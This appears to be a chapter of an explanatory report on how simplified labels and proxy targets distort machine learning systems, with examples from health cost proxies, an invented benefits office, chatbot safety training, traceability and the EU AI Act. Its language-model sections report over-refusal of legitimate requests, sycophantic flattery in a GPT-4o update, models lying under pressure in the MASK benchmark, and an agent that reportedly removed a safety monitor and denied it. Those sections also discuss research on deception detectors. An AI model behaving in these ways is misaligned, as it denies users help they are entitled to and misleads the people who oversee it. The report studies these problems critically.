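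The diversity of the training data mattered too, not just the choice of label. Models trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for models trained on equally large, diverse samples. All these predictions were weak for individual patients. The main model explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the grade explained 10%.

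The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery. Under a simulated rule that required severe pain and severe arthritis, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

### A procedure for choosing a target

These cases suggest a procedure that a team can follow before it commits to a target.

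1. Write down the outcome that the requirement names.
2. List the recorded outcomes that could stand in for it.
3. For each candidate, say which people it would misrepresent and why.
4. Train a model on each serious candidate and compare whom the models select.
5. Investigate the people on whom the models disagree.

Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) recommends describing the ideal target before working with the data. A team that starts with the available columns may define its goal by them, as CarCorp did. Writing the outcome down can also expose a hidden assumption. The health programme, for example, should help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. If some patients are too ill for extra appointments to help, even a perfect measure of illness would be the wrong target.

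In the third step, the team should ask what has to happen before an outcome enters the records. The health programme's answers might look like this.

| Candidate | What must happen before it is recorded | Whose need it would understate |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | The patient receives care and someone bills for it | Sick people who get little care |
| Avoidable costs | The patient goes to hospital | Sick people who stay away from hospital |
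| Active chronic conditions | Someone diagnoses the illness | People with undiagnosed illnesses, or with a single severe one |

A candidate measure can also overstate need. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short-staffed, regardless of how ill the patient is.

A team that suspects its labels are biased can specify how biased it thinks they are. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) treats the recorded label as a biased and noisy version of an unobserved fair label, and lets analysts specify how likely each kind of distortion is for each group. Suppose the invented benefits office serves two districts, each with 5,000 files and 100 frauds. It has investigated 60% of the frauds and 10% of everyone else in the east, but only 30% of the frauds and 2% of everyone else in the west.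 The "investigated before" field then marks 60 + 490 = 550 people in the east and 30 + 98 = 128 in the west. A model that predicted this field perfectly would flag more than four times as many people in the east as in the west, although fraud is equally common in both. To estimate these percentages, the office needs evidence from outside the field, such as a random sample of files that caseworkers investigate fully.

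The harm such a label does depends partly on the other data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested different amounts of label bias and found that it made models more unfair when the other columns revealed a person's group. In two datasets where those columns revealed little about group, even the maximum bias made no significant difference to the fairness measure. Removing addresses and closely related columns might therefore stop the office's model from singling out the east, though "investigated before" would still be a poor measure of fraud.

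The team should also check which patients have a recorded outcome. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's average error on the selected patients in its training data from its error in the population it will serve, and studies how to limit the second error when data on that population are scarce. Limiting that error helps only if the model is trained to predict the right outcome, because a model can predict everyone's medical bills accurately and still misjudge how much care they need.

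For the fourth step, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, provide a way to compare many targets at once. They put the predictions for K targets on a common scale and combine them into one score,

score(x) = Σ αₖ ŷₖ(x), where the weights αₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues then calculated whose selection depends on the weights. Using a public synthetic version of the hospital data, they found that changing the weights could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients, compared with a little over 2% when they kept one target and switched between almost equally accurate models. When the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected stayed the same whatever the weights. They see this as a strong justification for selecting those patients, but it is weaker if all the targets share a flaw. For example,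 someone who never sees a doctor will look healthy by all three of the hospital's measures.

They also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 5% on total costs and 95% on chronic conditions, which is close to predicting illness alone. The risk in this kind of search is that the mixture with the best racial balance may not be the one that best identifies people in need.

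Only the last step can show which target is better. Suppose the benefits office can open 300 files, and models trained on two different targets each pick 300, with 180 in common. Those 180 can't help the office choose between the targets, because it would open them either way. Caseworkers could investigate 40 of the 120 files that only the first model picked and 40 of the 120 that only the second picked. If they established fraud in 4 of the first sample and 12 of the second, the model trained on the second target would find roughly 24 more frauds for the same number of enquiries. The samples are small, so the estimate is rough, but it measures the outcome the office cares about. The caseworkers should also record which honest people each model picks, since a model that finds more fraud might do so by placing a heavier burden on one group.

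### Isn't every target a proxy?

Someone could object that this procedure only replaces one proxy with another. The number of chronic conditions is a proxy for need, just as a pain score is a proxy for pain. Obermeyer and colleagues say there is no single precise way to measure health, and Passi and Barocas say that translating a goal into a data problem is always imperfect. If every target is a proxy, we can't reject cost as a target just because it is one.

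Two proxies can miss the same number of patients but distribute those misses differently. If 100 patients need a programme, one proxy might miss 20 at random because of clerical errors that change from year to year, while another misses 20 who can't get to a clinic. If 25 of the 100 have no transport and include all 20 missed by the second proxy, that proxy gives a patient without transport a 20% chance of selection and everyone else a 100% chance. Over three years, the first proxy would miss about one patient every time (0.2³ = 0.8%), while the second would miss the same 20 every time.

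Judged by accuracy score alone, these proxies are equally good. To tell them apart, a team has to ask whether the proxy differs from the required outcome in cases that should be treated differently. This applies the permissibility test to cases that receive the same score, whether the proxy is a hospital bill, an arrest or a user's approval of a chatbot's answer. The answer depends on the action the team plans to take. For example, overpayment is a poor target for penalising fraud but a good one for correcting payments.

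A team has to measure the real outcome to check a proxy, but this takes far less data than training a model to predict that outcome directly. One data scientist in Guerdan and colleagues' study wanted to know whether changes to an online mathematics course helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team built a model that estimated reading ability from pupils' work in an early lesson, then compared the estimates with the scores it had. A benefits office could check its proxy in the same way with a few hundred interviews.

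Some outcomes, such as crimes that nobody discovers, can't be measured even in a small sample. The team can compare several proxies with different known flaws, but if they all depend on where the police patrol, agreement between them is only weak evidence that they track crime. The team can then claim only that the model predicts arrests, not crime, and whoever uses it has to decide whether a predicted arrest justifies the action they plan to take.

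## Simplified labels in the training of language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text instead of choosing from a list of categories. Simple labels still shape what it writes, because developers train it on judgments of its answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Each rating is a kind of label. If two answers treat the user very differently but get the same rating, the training will not favour the better one.

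### Harmful and legitimate requests

Developers don't want chatbots to help people make bombs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that, to handle such requests, developers used to train models to treat every prompt as either safe or unsafe, and to answer safe prompts in full and refuse unsafe ones.

The method works for openly malicious prompts but handles dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, badly. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked the company's o3 model for the electrical details of setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full, but it refused when they asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious wording.

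An action table shows the difficulty. Assume that the developer wants to help legitimate users and must not help attackers.

| Who is asking | Answer in full | Refuse | Give general guidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firework technician | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Someone secretly planning an attack | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

Both people may type the same words, so any label based on the prompt applies to both. If only the first two actions are available, that label fails the permissibility test, and a better prompt classifier won't fix this. The third action is permissible in both rows, like the neutral enquiry in the benefits office.

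Yuan and colleagues added this third action in a method called safe completions, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. During fine-tuning, the model learns from three kinds of answer: a direct one, a safe completion that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

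r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to the firework question scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and general guidance scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards (h × s) are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the guidance. However, the product also removes a distinction, because an answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 gets the same reward as one with h = 0.5 and s = 1, although the first mildly violates the safety policy and the second doesn't.

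OpenAI also rewrote its policy of having the model refuse prompts that seemed to seek instructions for wrongdoing. The model should now refuse if its answer would make it materially easier to cause harm, so it may give an overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. It should also refuse anyone who states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A grading model assessed answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the first comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on others. In the second, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts. Human reviewers, who didn't see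 OpenAI's policy, then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

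On malicious prompts, safe completions raised helpfulness in the controlled pair by more than one point on a four-point scale. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model can gain a point just by adding safety advice to its refusals. Safe completions also remove the need to guess who is asking, but they do so by giving the technician the same limited answer as the attacker. GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested the manufacturer's data sheet and the relevant fire standards.

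Other researchers are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes a method that adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. Tests that count only answers and refusals can't show whether such changes work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task with targets of increasing risk, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from tightly regulated organisms. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. At the highest level of risk, nine of 18 leading models showed a pattern of hedging while giving partial help, which a binary score can't detect.

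A refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. A model that refuses a third of the requests at random has the same rate as one that refuses exactly the riskiest third. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's J, which is the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. The model that refuses at random would score 0, and the other would score 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. Even J depends on a debatable label, because it counts refusal as the right response to the riskiest requests. One of these requests is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which a researcher might want to use to neutralise the toxin.

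The word "refusal" can cover different events. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a filter that blocks the prompt, a refusal that the model writes, and a filter that catches the finished answer. On one test of excessive refusal, the prompt filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The prompt filter was therefore responsible for nearly three-quarters of the total, and retraining the model wouldn't have changed the filter's decisions. Counting refusals automatically causes further errors. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge that assessed the whole answer put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers anyway.

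Some requests involve breaking a rule that may not deserve obedience. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used a model to generate 1,290 cases in which users ask for help getting round rules, including one about a journalist facing authoritarian censorship. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests to evade rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still declined to help.

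Some caution is reasonable, since a user can describe a fair rule as unjust and a chatbot usually can't check. But Pattison and colleagues kept only cases where the description made the injustice obvious, and the models refused even when the request raised no separate safety concern. Safe completions alone wouldn't solve this problem, because they limit how much an answer helps with wrongdoing but don't determine whether breaking a particular rule is wrong.

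### Pleasing and serving the user

Most requests aren't dangerous, and for these developers rely heavily on people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

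If 75% of raters prefer answer A, its score should be ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. The gap is the same whether they preferred A for finding a flaw in their plan or for praising the plan. The preference label doesn't record whether the answer served the user or only pleased them.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Users usually give a thumbs-down because something went wrong, but they may give a thumbs-up either because the answer helped them or because it made them feel good.

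The effect of adding such a signal depends on its weight. Suppose the existing signals give a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If only the existing signals count, the frank answer wins. If both count equally, the two answers tie at 0.7, and if the thumbs signal counts for any more than that, the flattering one wins. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation of what happened. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily.)

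Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is dangerous when people ask a chatbot for advice about their lives. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

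Before the release, the model had done well on most of OpenAI's prepared sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But this test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it shared a weakness with the new training signal. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned of this problem when a team tests a model against its own proxy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion. It released the model on the strength of the good results, and later called that decision a mistake.

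Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had drawn the distinction in its policy but had no measurement of sycophancy when deciding whether to launch.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, and to give testers' impressions more weight even when A/B tests look good. It didn't publish sycophancy scores from before and after the change, so the episode doesn't show how well these remedies work. In March 2026 the company released a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible with few examples. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), newer models comply better, although part of the improvement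 comes from judging older models by newer rules.

### Lying and being wrong

A chatbot may make a false statement because it has learned something false, or it may contradict what it otherwise treats as true. More knowledge can correct the first problem but not the second. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty merge the two because they only compare answers with the facts, so a model that knows more appears more honest.

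MASK separates accuracy from honesty by comparing what the model states under pressure (S), what it believes (B) and the truth (T). The model is accurate if B = T, and MASK counts a statement as a lie if S contradicts B. For example, T could be the official American poverty rate for 2020, which was 11.4%.

| Belief | Statement | Accurate? | Honest? | Result if a test checks only the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
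| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| 9% | 9% | No | Yes | Fail |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No | Fail |
| 9% | 11.4% | No | No | Pass |

The ordinary test gives the same result for the honest mistake in the second row and the lie in the third. It also passes the lie in the last row, because that statement happens to be true.

Ren and colleagues get the model's statement by giving it a prompt that creates a reason to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, including asking the model to invent statistics or to stand by an earlier falsehood. Ren and colleagues find the model's belief by asking about the same fact three times without pressure, with two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, they record no belief and don't count a lie. A second model works out what each answer implies about the fact,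 and a program compares the results.

The researchers tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among ten well-known models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Among 27 models compared, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (rank correlation −0.60). Scores on a test that merged accuracy with honesty could have risen while honesty was getting worse.

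MASK's main score also merges evasions with honest answers. It is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues report evasions separately, which reveals that no leading model they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. They also tried two remedies on small Llama 2 models, but neither came close to eliminating lies. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for one model and 8.8 for another, while adjusting the models' internal representations raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

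The definition of lying the researchers adopt also requires an intention to make someone believe the statement. MASK doesn't test for this intention, because its designers tried to build it into the scenarios. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that designing scenarios this way isn't enough for labelling individual examples. They are interested in detectors that could reveal when a model is strategically deceiving people, perhaps from the activity inside its network. Testing such a detector requires examples that are correctly labelled as deceptive or honest.

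In one MASK scenario, the model plays an agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK's rules would label this answer dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to send it prompts like MASK's, it very often named AI safety researchers or engineers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

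The two groups of researchers interpret similar evidence differently. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure, and its admissions and denials of lying matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. They take this to confirm that the model had lied. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini almost always dropped its assigned identity when told to stop role-playing, which suggests that it had been playing a part. An admission shows that the model could recognise its statement as false, but not whether it was lying or acting.

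A model may also mislead people by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. In other cases, the prompt seems to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so when questioned, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere.

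Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. One is to use the reasoning that many models write before answering. A written plan to deceive is good evidence of deception, but if a team labels only such cases as deceptive, it can't test whether its detector would find deception that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Another is to train a known belief into the model, but the team must check that the model holds it. A third is to detect any statement that contradicts the model's beliefs, whatever its purpose. This avoids the question of intention but not the questions about role-play and changing beliefs.

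The right label depends on the decision it will inform. A false statement misleads a customer whether the model was scheming or acting a part, so MASK's broad label suits a rule that chatbots must not knowingly tell users falsehoods. A developer deciding whether to stop using a model because it may be working against its operators needs the narrower label. Smith and colleagues think that better evidence may come from models that take actions, since a model's actions can contradict its statements. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The contradiction is clearer than in a role-play, though someone would still have to rule out simpler explanations for the denial.

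### How much detail the labels need

Simple labels are quicker to collect. A user can press a thumbs-up button in a second, while an expert may need an hour to judge whether advice was sound. Graders can also apply simple labels more consistently, and outsiders can check them more easily. For example, it is easier to verify that a model refused than that an answer deserved 0.6 for helpfulness. Weidener and colleagues used three models to judge degrees of compliance and sent items to human reviewers only when agreement fell below 0.5, although the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. In MASK, the automated labels agreed with manual ones in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

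OpenAI made a broader case for explicit rules in March 2026. It argued that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, since the model rarely has full information about a user's situation, and that they let the public debate what a model should refuse. Nobody could debate this if the only rule were "be helpful and safe" and the refusals were left to the model. OpenAI therefore used a small set of hard rules that users can't change, mostly against serious harm, and a larger set of user-adjustable defaults.

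In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec to put more emphasis on judgment. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new Spec groups its guidance under five values, led by faithfulness to human intent, and drops most detailed rules about style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

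The new Spec therefore distinguishes pleasing users from serving them. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises models that seek immediate approval, but also those that make the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should point out consequences that the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. This division of responsibility is sensible but difficult to label, because a grader has to judge whether a warning helped someone think or was an attempt to steer them, and may not know enough about the person to tell.

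Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main objection is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious criticism because examples are most useful where two readers of the same rule might disagree. OpenAI had written in March that its examples often concern prompts near an important decision boundary.

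There is little evidence yet on whether broader guidance produces better behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully reflect the new Spec, and it hasn't published results from the training methods it is exploring. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents and lists eight open problems.

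The best evidence for richer labels is the controlled test of safe completions, because the two models differed only in their safety training. The change was modest: the method replaced a two-way choice with three kinds of answer and two graded scores. The test supports adding detail where a simple label covers cases that need different treatment. A "refuse" label is still enough when someone openly asks for help with a massacre, and the test doesn't show that developers should replace firm rules with open-ended judgment.

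Developers can also record safety, accuracy and user approval separately for each answer and combine them only when training requires a single number. For the GPT-4o update, scoring the soundness of the advice separately could have shown approval rising while the quality of the advice fell. Scoring every answer this way would be expensive, but a few thousand carefully judged answers would reveal a large gap between approval and quality.

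## Tracing labels and objectives back to the requirement

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the update that flattered users, but it had no launch test for that rule. Software engineers would say the rule lacked a trace link, which is a recorded connection between a requirement and the label, dataset, objective or test meant to fulfil it. Aircraft makers have kept such links for decades. A team that simplifies a machine learning task can use these links to find which requirements the change affects.

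### Following a requirement in both directions

Requirements traceability is the ability to follow a requirement through its whole life, forwards and backwards. In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (1994), Gotel and Finkelstein drew on studies of more than 100 practitioners and divided traceability into two parts. Pre-specification traceability connects a written requirement to its origins, such as a law, an interview or the minutes of a meeting. Post-specification traceability connects it to what engineers build from it, including designs, code and tests. Most problems blamed on poor traceability came from inadequate links to origins.

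A modeller at the invented benefits office who wants to merge "mistake" and "fraud" needs both kinds of link. Links forward from the duty to penalise only fraud show which labels and tests depend on the distinction, and links back to the duty's origin show who can agree to drop the duty. The head of policy can't waive it if it comes from a statute, but perhaps she can if it comes from an old office custom.

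The origin of a target matters too. CarCorp's credit score cutoff of 500 came from market research and word of mouth. If this had been noted beside the target, later readers would have known that the cutoff was a rule of thumb and not a condition that dealers had set.

### Choices that nobody asked for

Developers have to make choices that the requirements leave open. Suppose an aircraft's computer must warn the pilot when the plane is flying too slowly. The speed sensor is noisy, so a programmer averages its readings over two seconds. The requirements don't include this averaging, and it delays the warning.

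Aviation engineers call such an addition a derived requirement, a term used throughout DO-178C, the guidance that makers of airborne software follow to satisfy regulators. *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, from the training company AFuzion, explains that a derived requirement may have no parent requirement and therefore needs extra safety review. According to Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, the software and hardware teams must pass these requirements up to the people responsible for the design and safety of the whole aircraft. The programmer may be right to average the readings, but someone who knows how fast a pilot has to react should make that decision.

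The review is necessary because software checks can't replace it. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out the argument that DO-178C implies but never states in full. They observe that this argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the wider system. If a programmer's choice never reaches that safety process, the software can pass every check against its requirements without anyone judging whether the choice is safe. The 2011 revision added more feedback paths between software and system teams, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

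A label merge should count as a derived requirement. It isn't in the policy, the developers introduced it to make their task manageable, and it changes what the whole system can do. The modellers can't judge its effect by themselves, because that depends on letters that another department sends. The same goes for a proxy target, a rule for leaving out difficult files, and the weights a loss function gives to different errors.

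The label "overpaid" has a parent requirement, the duty to correct overpayments. But the original labels also served the duty to penalise only fraud, and merging them removes that connection. Since a merged label will usually have some legitimate parent requirement, the team should treat every merge as derived without debating each case.

A large project may involve hundreds of such choices, and reviewers who receive all of them will soon stop reading. The team can use its action table to decide which ones need attention.

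| Rows of the action table for the merged categories | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Identical | Records the merge and carries on |
| Different, but with a permitted action in common | Asks the policy's owner to approve the merge, and limits the label to the shared actions |
| No permitted action in common | Keeps the labels apart, or adds a later step that restores the distinction before anyone acts |

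Two names for the same complaint belong in the top row. "Overpaid" belongs in the bottom row if the office has only its original three actions, but moves to the middle row if a neutral enquiry is added as a fourth.

### A trace table for the benefits office

The table below follows one duty, to penalise a claimant only for fraud, from the policy to the letter. The last column shows each item after the team merges "mistake" and "fraud".

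| Item | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Penalise a claimant only for fraud | Unchanged |
| Label definition | "Fraud": the evidence shows that the claimant meant to deceive | Link broken. "Overpaid": the payment was too high, whatever the claimant meant |
| Annotation guide | Look for evidence of intent, and write "undetermined" if there is too little | Compare the payment with the entitlement |
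| Training objective | Calling a mistake fraud costs 10, and calling fraud a mistake costs 4 | Every wrong label costs 1 |
| Test | The model labels at most 16 of 1,600 honest mistakes as fraud | At least 95% of labels are right |
| Action | "Fraud" sends the file to a caseworker, who must establish intent before any penalty | No label can start the penalty process |

The limit of 16 assumes that the office will tolerate a needless fraud investigation for one honest claimant in a hundred. Safety engineers also work down from a tolerable failure rate to a test limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing plane approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the alert to fail once in 1,000 flight hours. From this, engineers allow the learned component 4 missed detections in 10,000 flights,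 then halve that limit because a plane passes two such signs on an average flight.

The model's developers can't use that limit yet, because it applies to signs and they score the model on single images. The system collects 12 results for a sign and confirms it only if enough of them are detections, so Pai has to work out how often the model may miss the sign in one image. Current aviation guidance doesn't explain how to do this. A team that chooses 95% accuracy because it sounds high has skipped the derivation. With the earlier figures, the office's first model labeled 400 honest claimants as frauds and would fail the test of 16, while the second labeled none of them as frauds and would pass.

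After the merge, the annotation guide fits the label, the objective fits the guide, and the test fits the objective, so someone who checks only that each item matches the one above it may overlook the single mismatch, between the duty and the label. An easy way to find it is to trace two files down the table that the duty treats differently, one from a claimant who misread the form and one from a claimant who lied. The original label definition separates them, but the merged one gives them the same label, and they are then treated the same at every step through to the letter.

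Merging labels can also change what a requirement means without changing its wording. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a specification for a learned system as an evaluation dataset, a set of measures, and a threshold for each measure. A version of the system passes if it meets every threshold on that dataset. Suppose the office requires 95% accuracy. Its first model fails at 91.8% when the evaluation data has three labels and passes at 96.8% when it has two, though nothing else has changed.

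Alenezi also points out that a system's behaviour depends jointly on its code, data and model, so reproducing past behaviour requires keeping the matching version of each. For the office, that includes the version of the label set. A reviewer who looks only at code changes may never see a merge that someone made in a spreadsheet.

### The change record

When a team does merge labels, it should write a change record and attach it to the row that breaks.

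| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | "Mistake" and "fraud" become "overpaid" |
| Reason | Caseworkers barely beat chance when judging intent from the file |
| Proposed by | Modelling team |
| Approved by | Head of penalties policy, after legal advice |
| Distinction lost | Whether the claimant meant to deceive |
| Duty affected | Penalise a claimant only for fraud |
| Actions now barred | Any penalty, prosecution or stopped payment based on this label |
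| Actions still allowed | Correcting the payment, asking for an explanation |
| How to reverse it | Original labels kept with version 3 of the data |
| Review date | In six months, or sooner if anyone proposes a new use |

The record should also include the accuracy figures from before and after the merge. Someone accountable for the penalties has to approve the merge, because a modeller who approved it would again be setting policy unintentionally.

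The list of barred actions protects claimants only if it reaches the people who send the letters. The manager who sent penalty notices before the intent model was ready might never have read a list kept in the modelling team's files. The office can build the restriction into its letter software, so that staff can print a penalty notice only after entering the reference number of a caseworker's finding of fraud.

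It also helps to record what kind of change this is. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from a standard formula in requirements engineering,

D, S ⊨ R,

which means that if the assumptions D about the world hold, a system built to specification S will satisfy the requirements R. When a system fails, the team can change S, refine R, or state D more precisely. In their driving simulations, a car failed to brake for some small children. That was a real failure, because children do cross roads. They treated failures in extreme fog differently, as a sign that the team hadn't properly defined the conditions in which the car should drive. Ruling out fog is then a change to D, and it is honest only if the car really stays off the road in fog.

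In the benefits office, merging the labels changes R from "penalise only fraud" to "find overpayments", although teams tend to log a merge as data preparation, which is a change to S. Leaving out files where intent is unclear changes D, because it assumes that no such files will arrive. Both changes need approval from outside the modelling team.

### Assurance cases and the EU AI Act

Some industries go further and require an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building an assurance case for a machine learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team produces evidence and the part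 of the argument it supports.

The requirements and data stages are the important ones for a label merge. The team must argue that the component's requirements capture what the wider system needs from it, and then that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to meet those requirements. If the benefits team merged its labels during data preparation, it would have to explain how data with no "fraud" label can meet a requirement about fraud. But if the team had already written "find overpayments" into the component's requirements, it could easily argue that the merged data meet them. A reviewer should therefore compare the component's requirements with the original policy before reading anything else.

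ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024, applies similar ideas to AI in road vehicles. The category a car's software gives a person can affect the path it predicts for them, as in the Uber crash of 2018. The standard covers the derivation of safety requirements, the datasets and the assurance argument. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several standards that require argued, traceable evidence. Both methods are mainly about physical harm. A benefits office could use the same structure, but it would have to treat a wrongful penalty as the hazard.

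The European Union's AI Act makes part of this record compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires providers to prepare technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must cover the key design choices and the reasons for them, including "the main classification choices" and "what the system is designed to optimise for". It must also describe how the provider labelled the data and, as Arief and colleagues note, include dated and signed test reports. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the invented office's system would probably fall under these rules if it were in the EU.

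The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both new dates.

Even then, a provider could truthfully write that its system classifies payments as "correct" or "overpaid" and optimises accuracy. Annex IV requires the provider to give reasons for the choice, but it doesn't explicitly require a record of which distinctions the provider considered and dropped, or which actions the remaining labels can't justify. A team that attaches its change records to the documentation will give a regulator much more information.

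### When a link exists and is wrong

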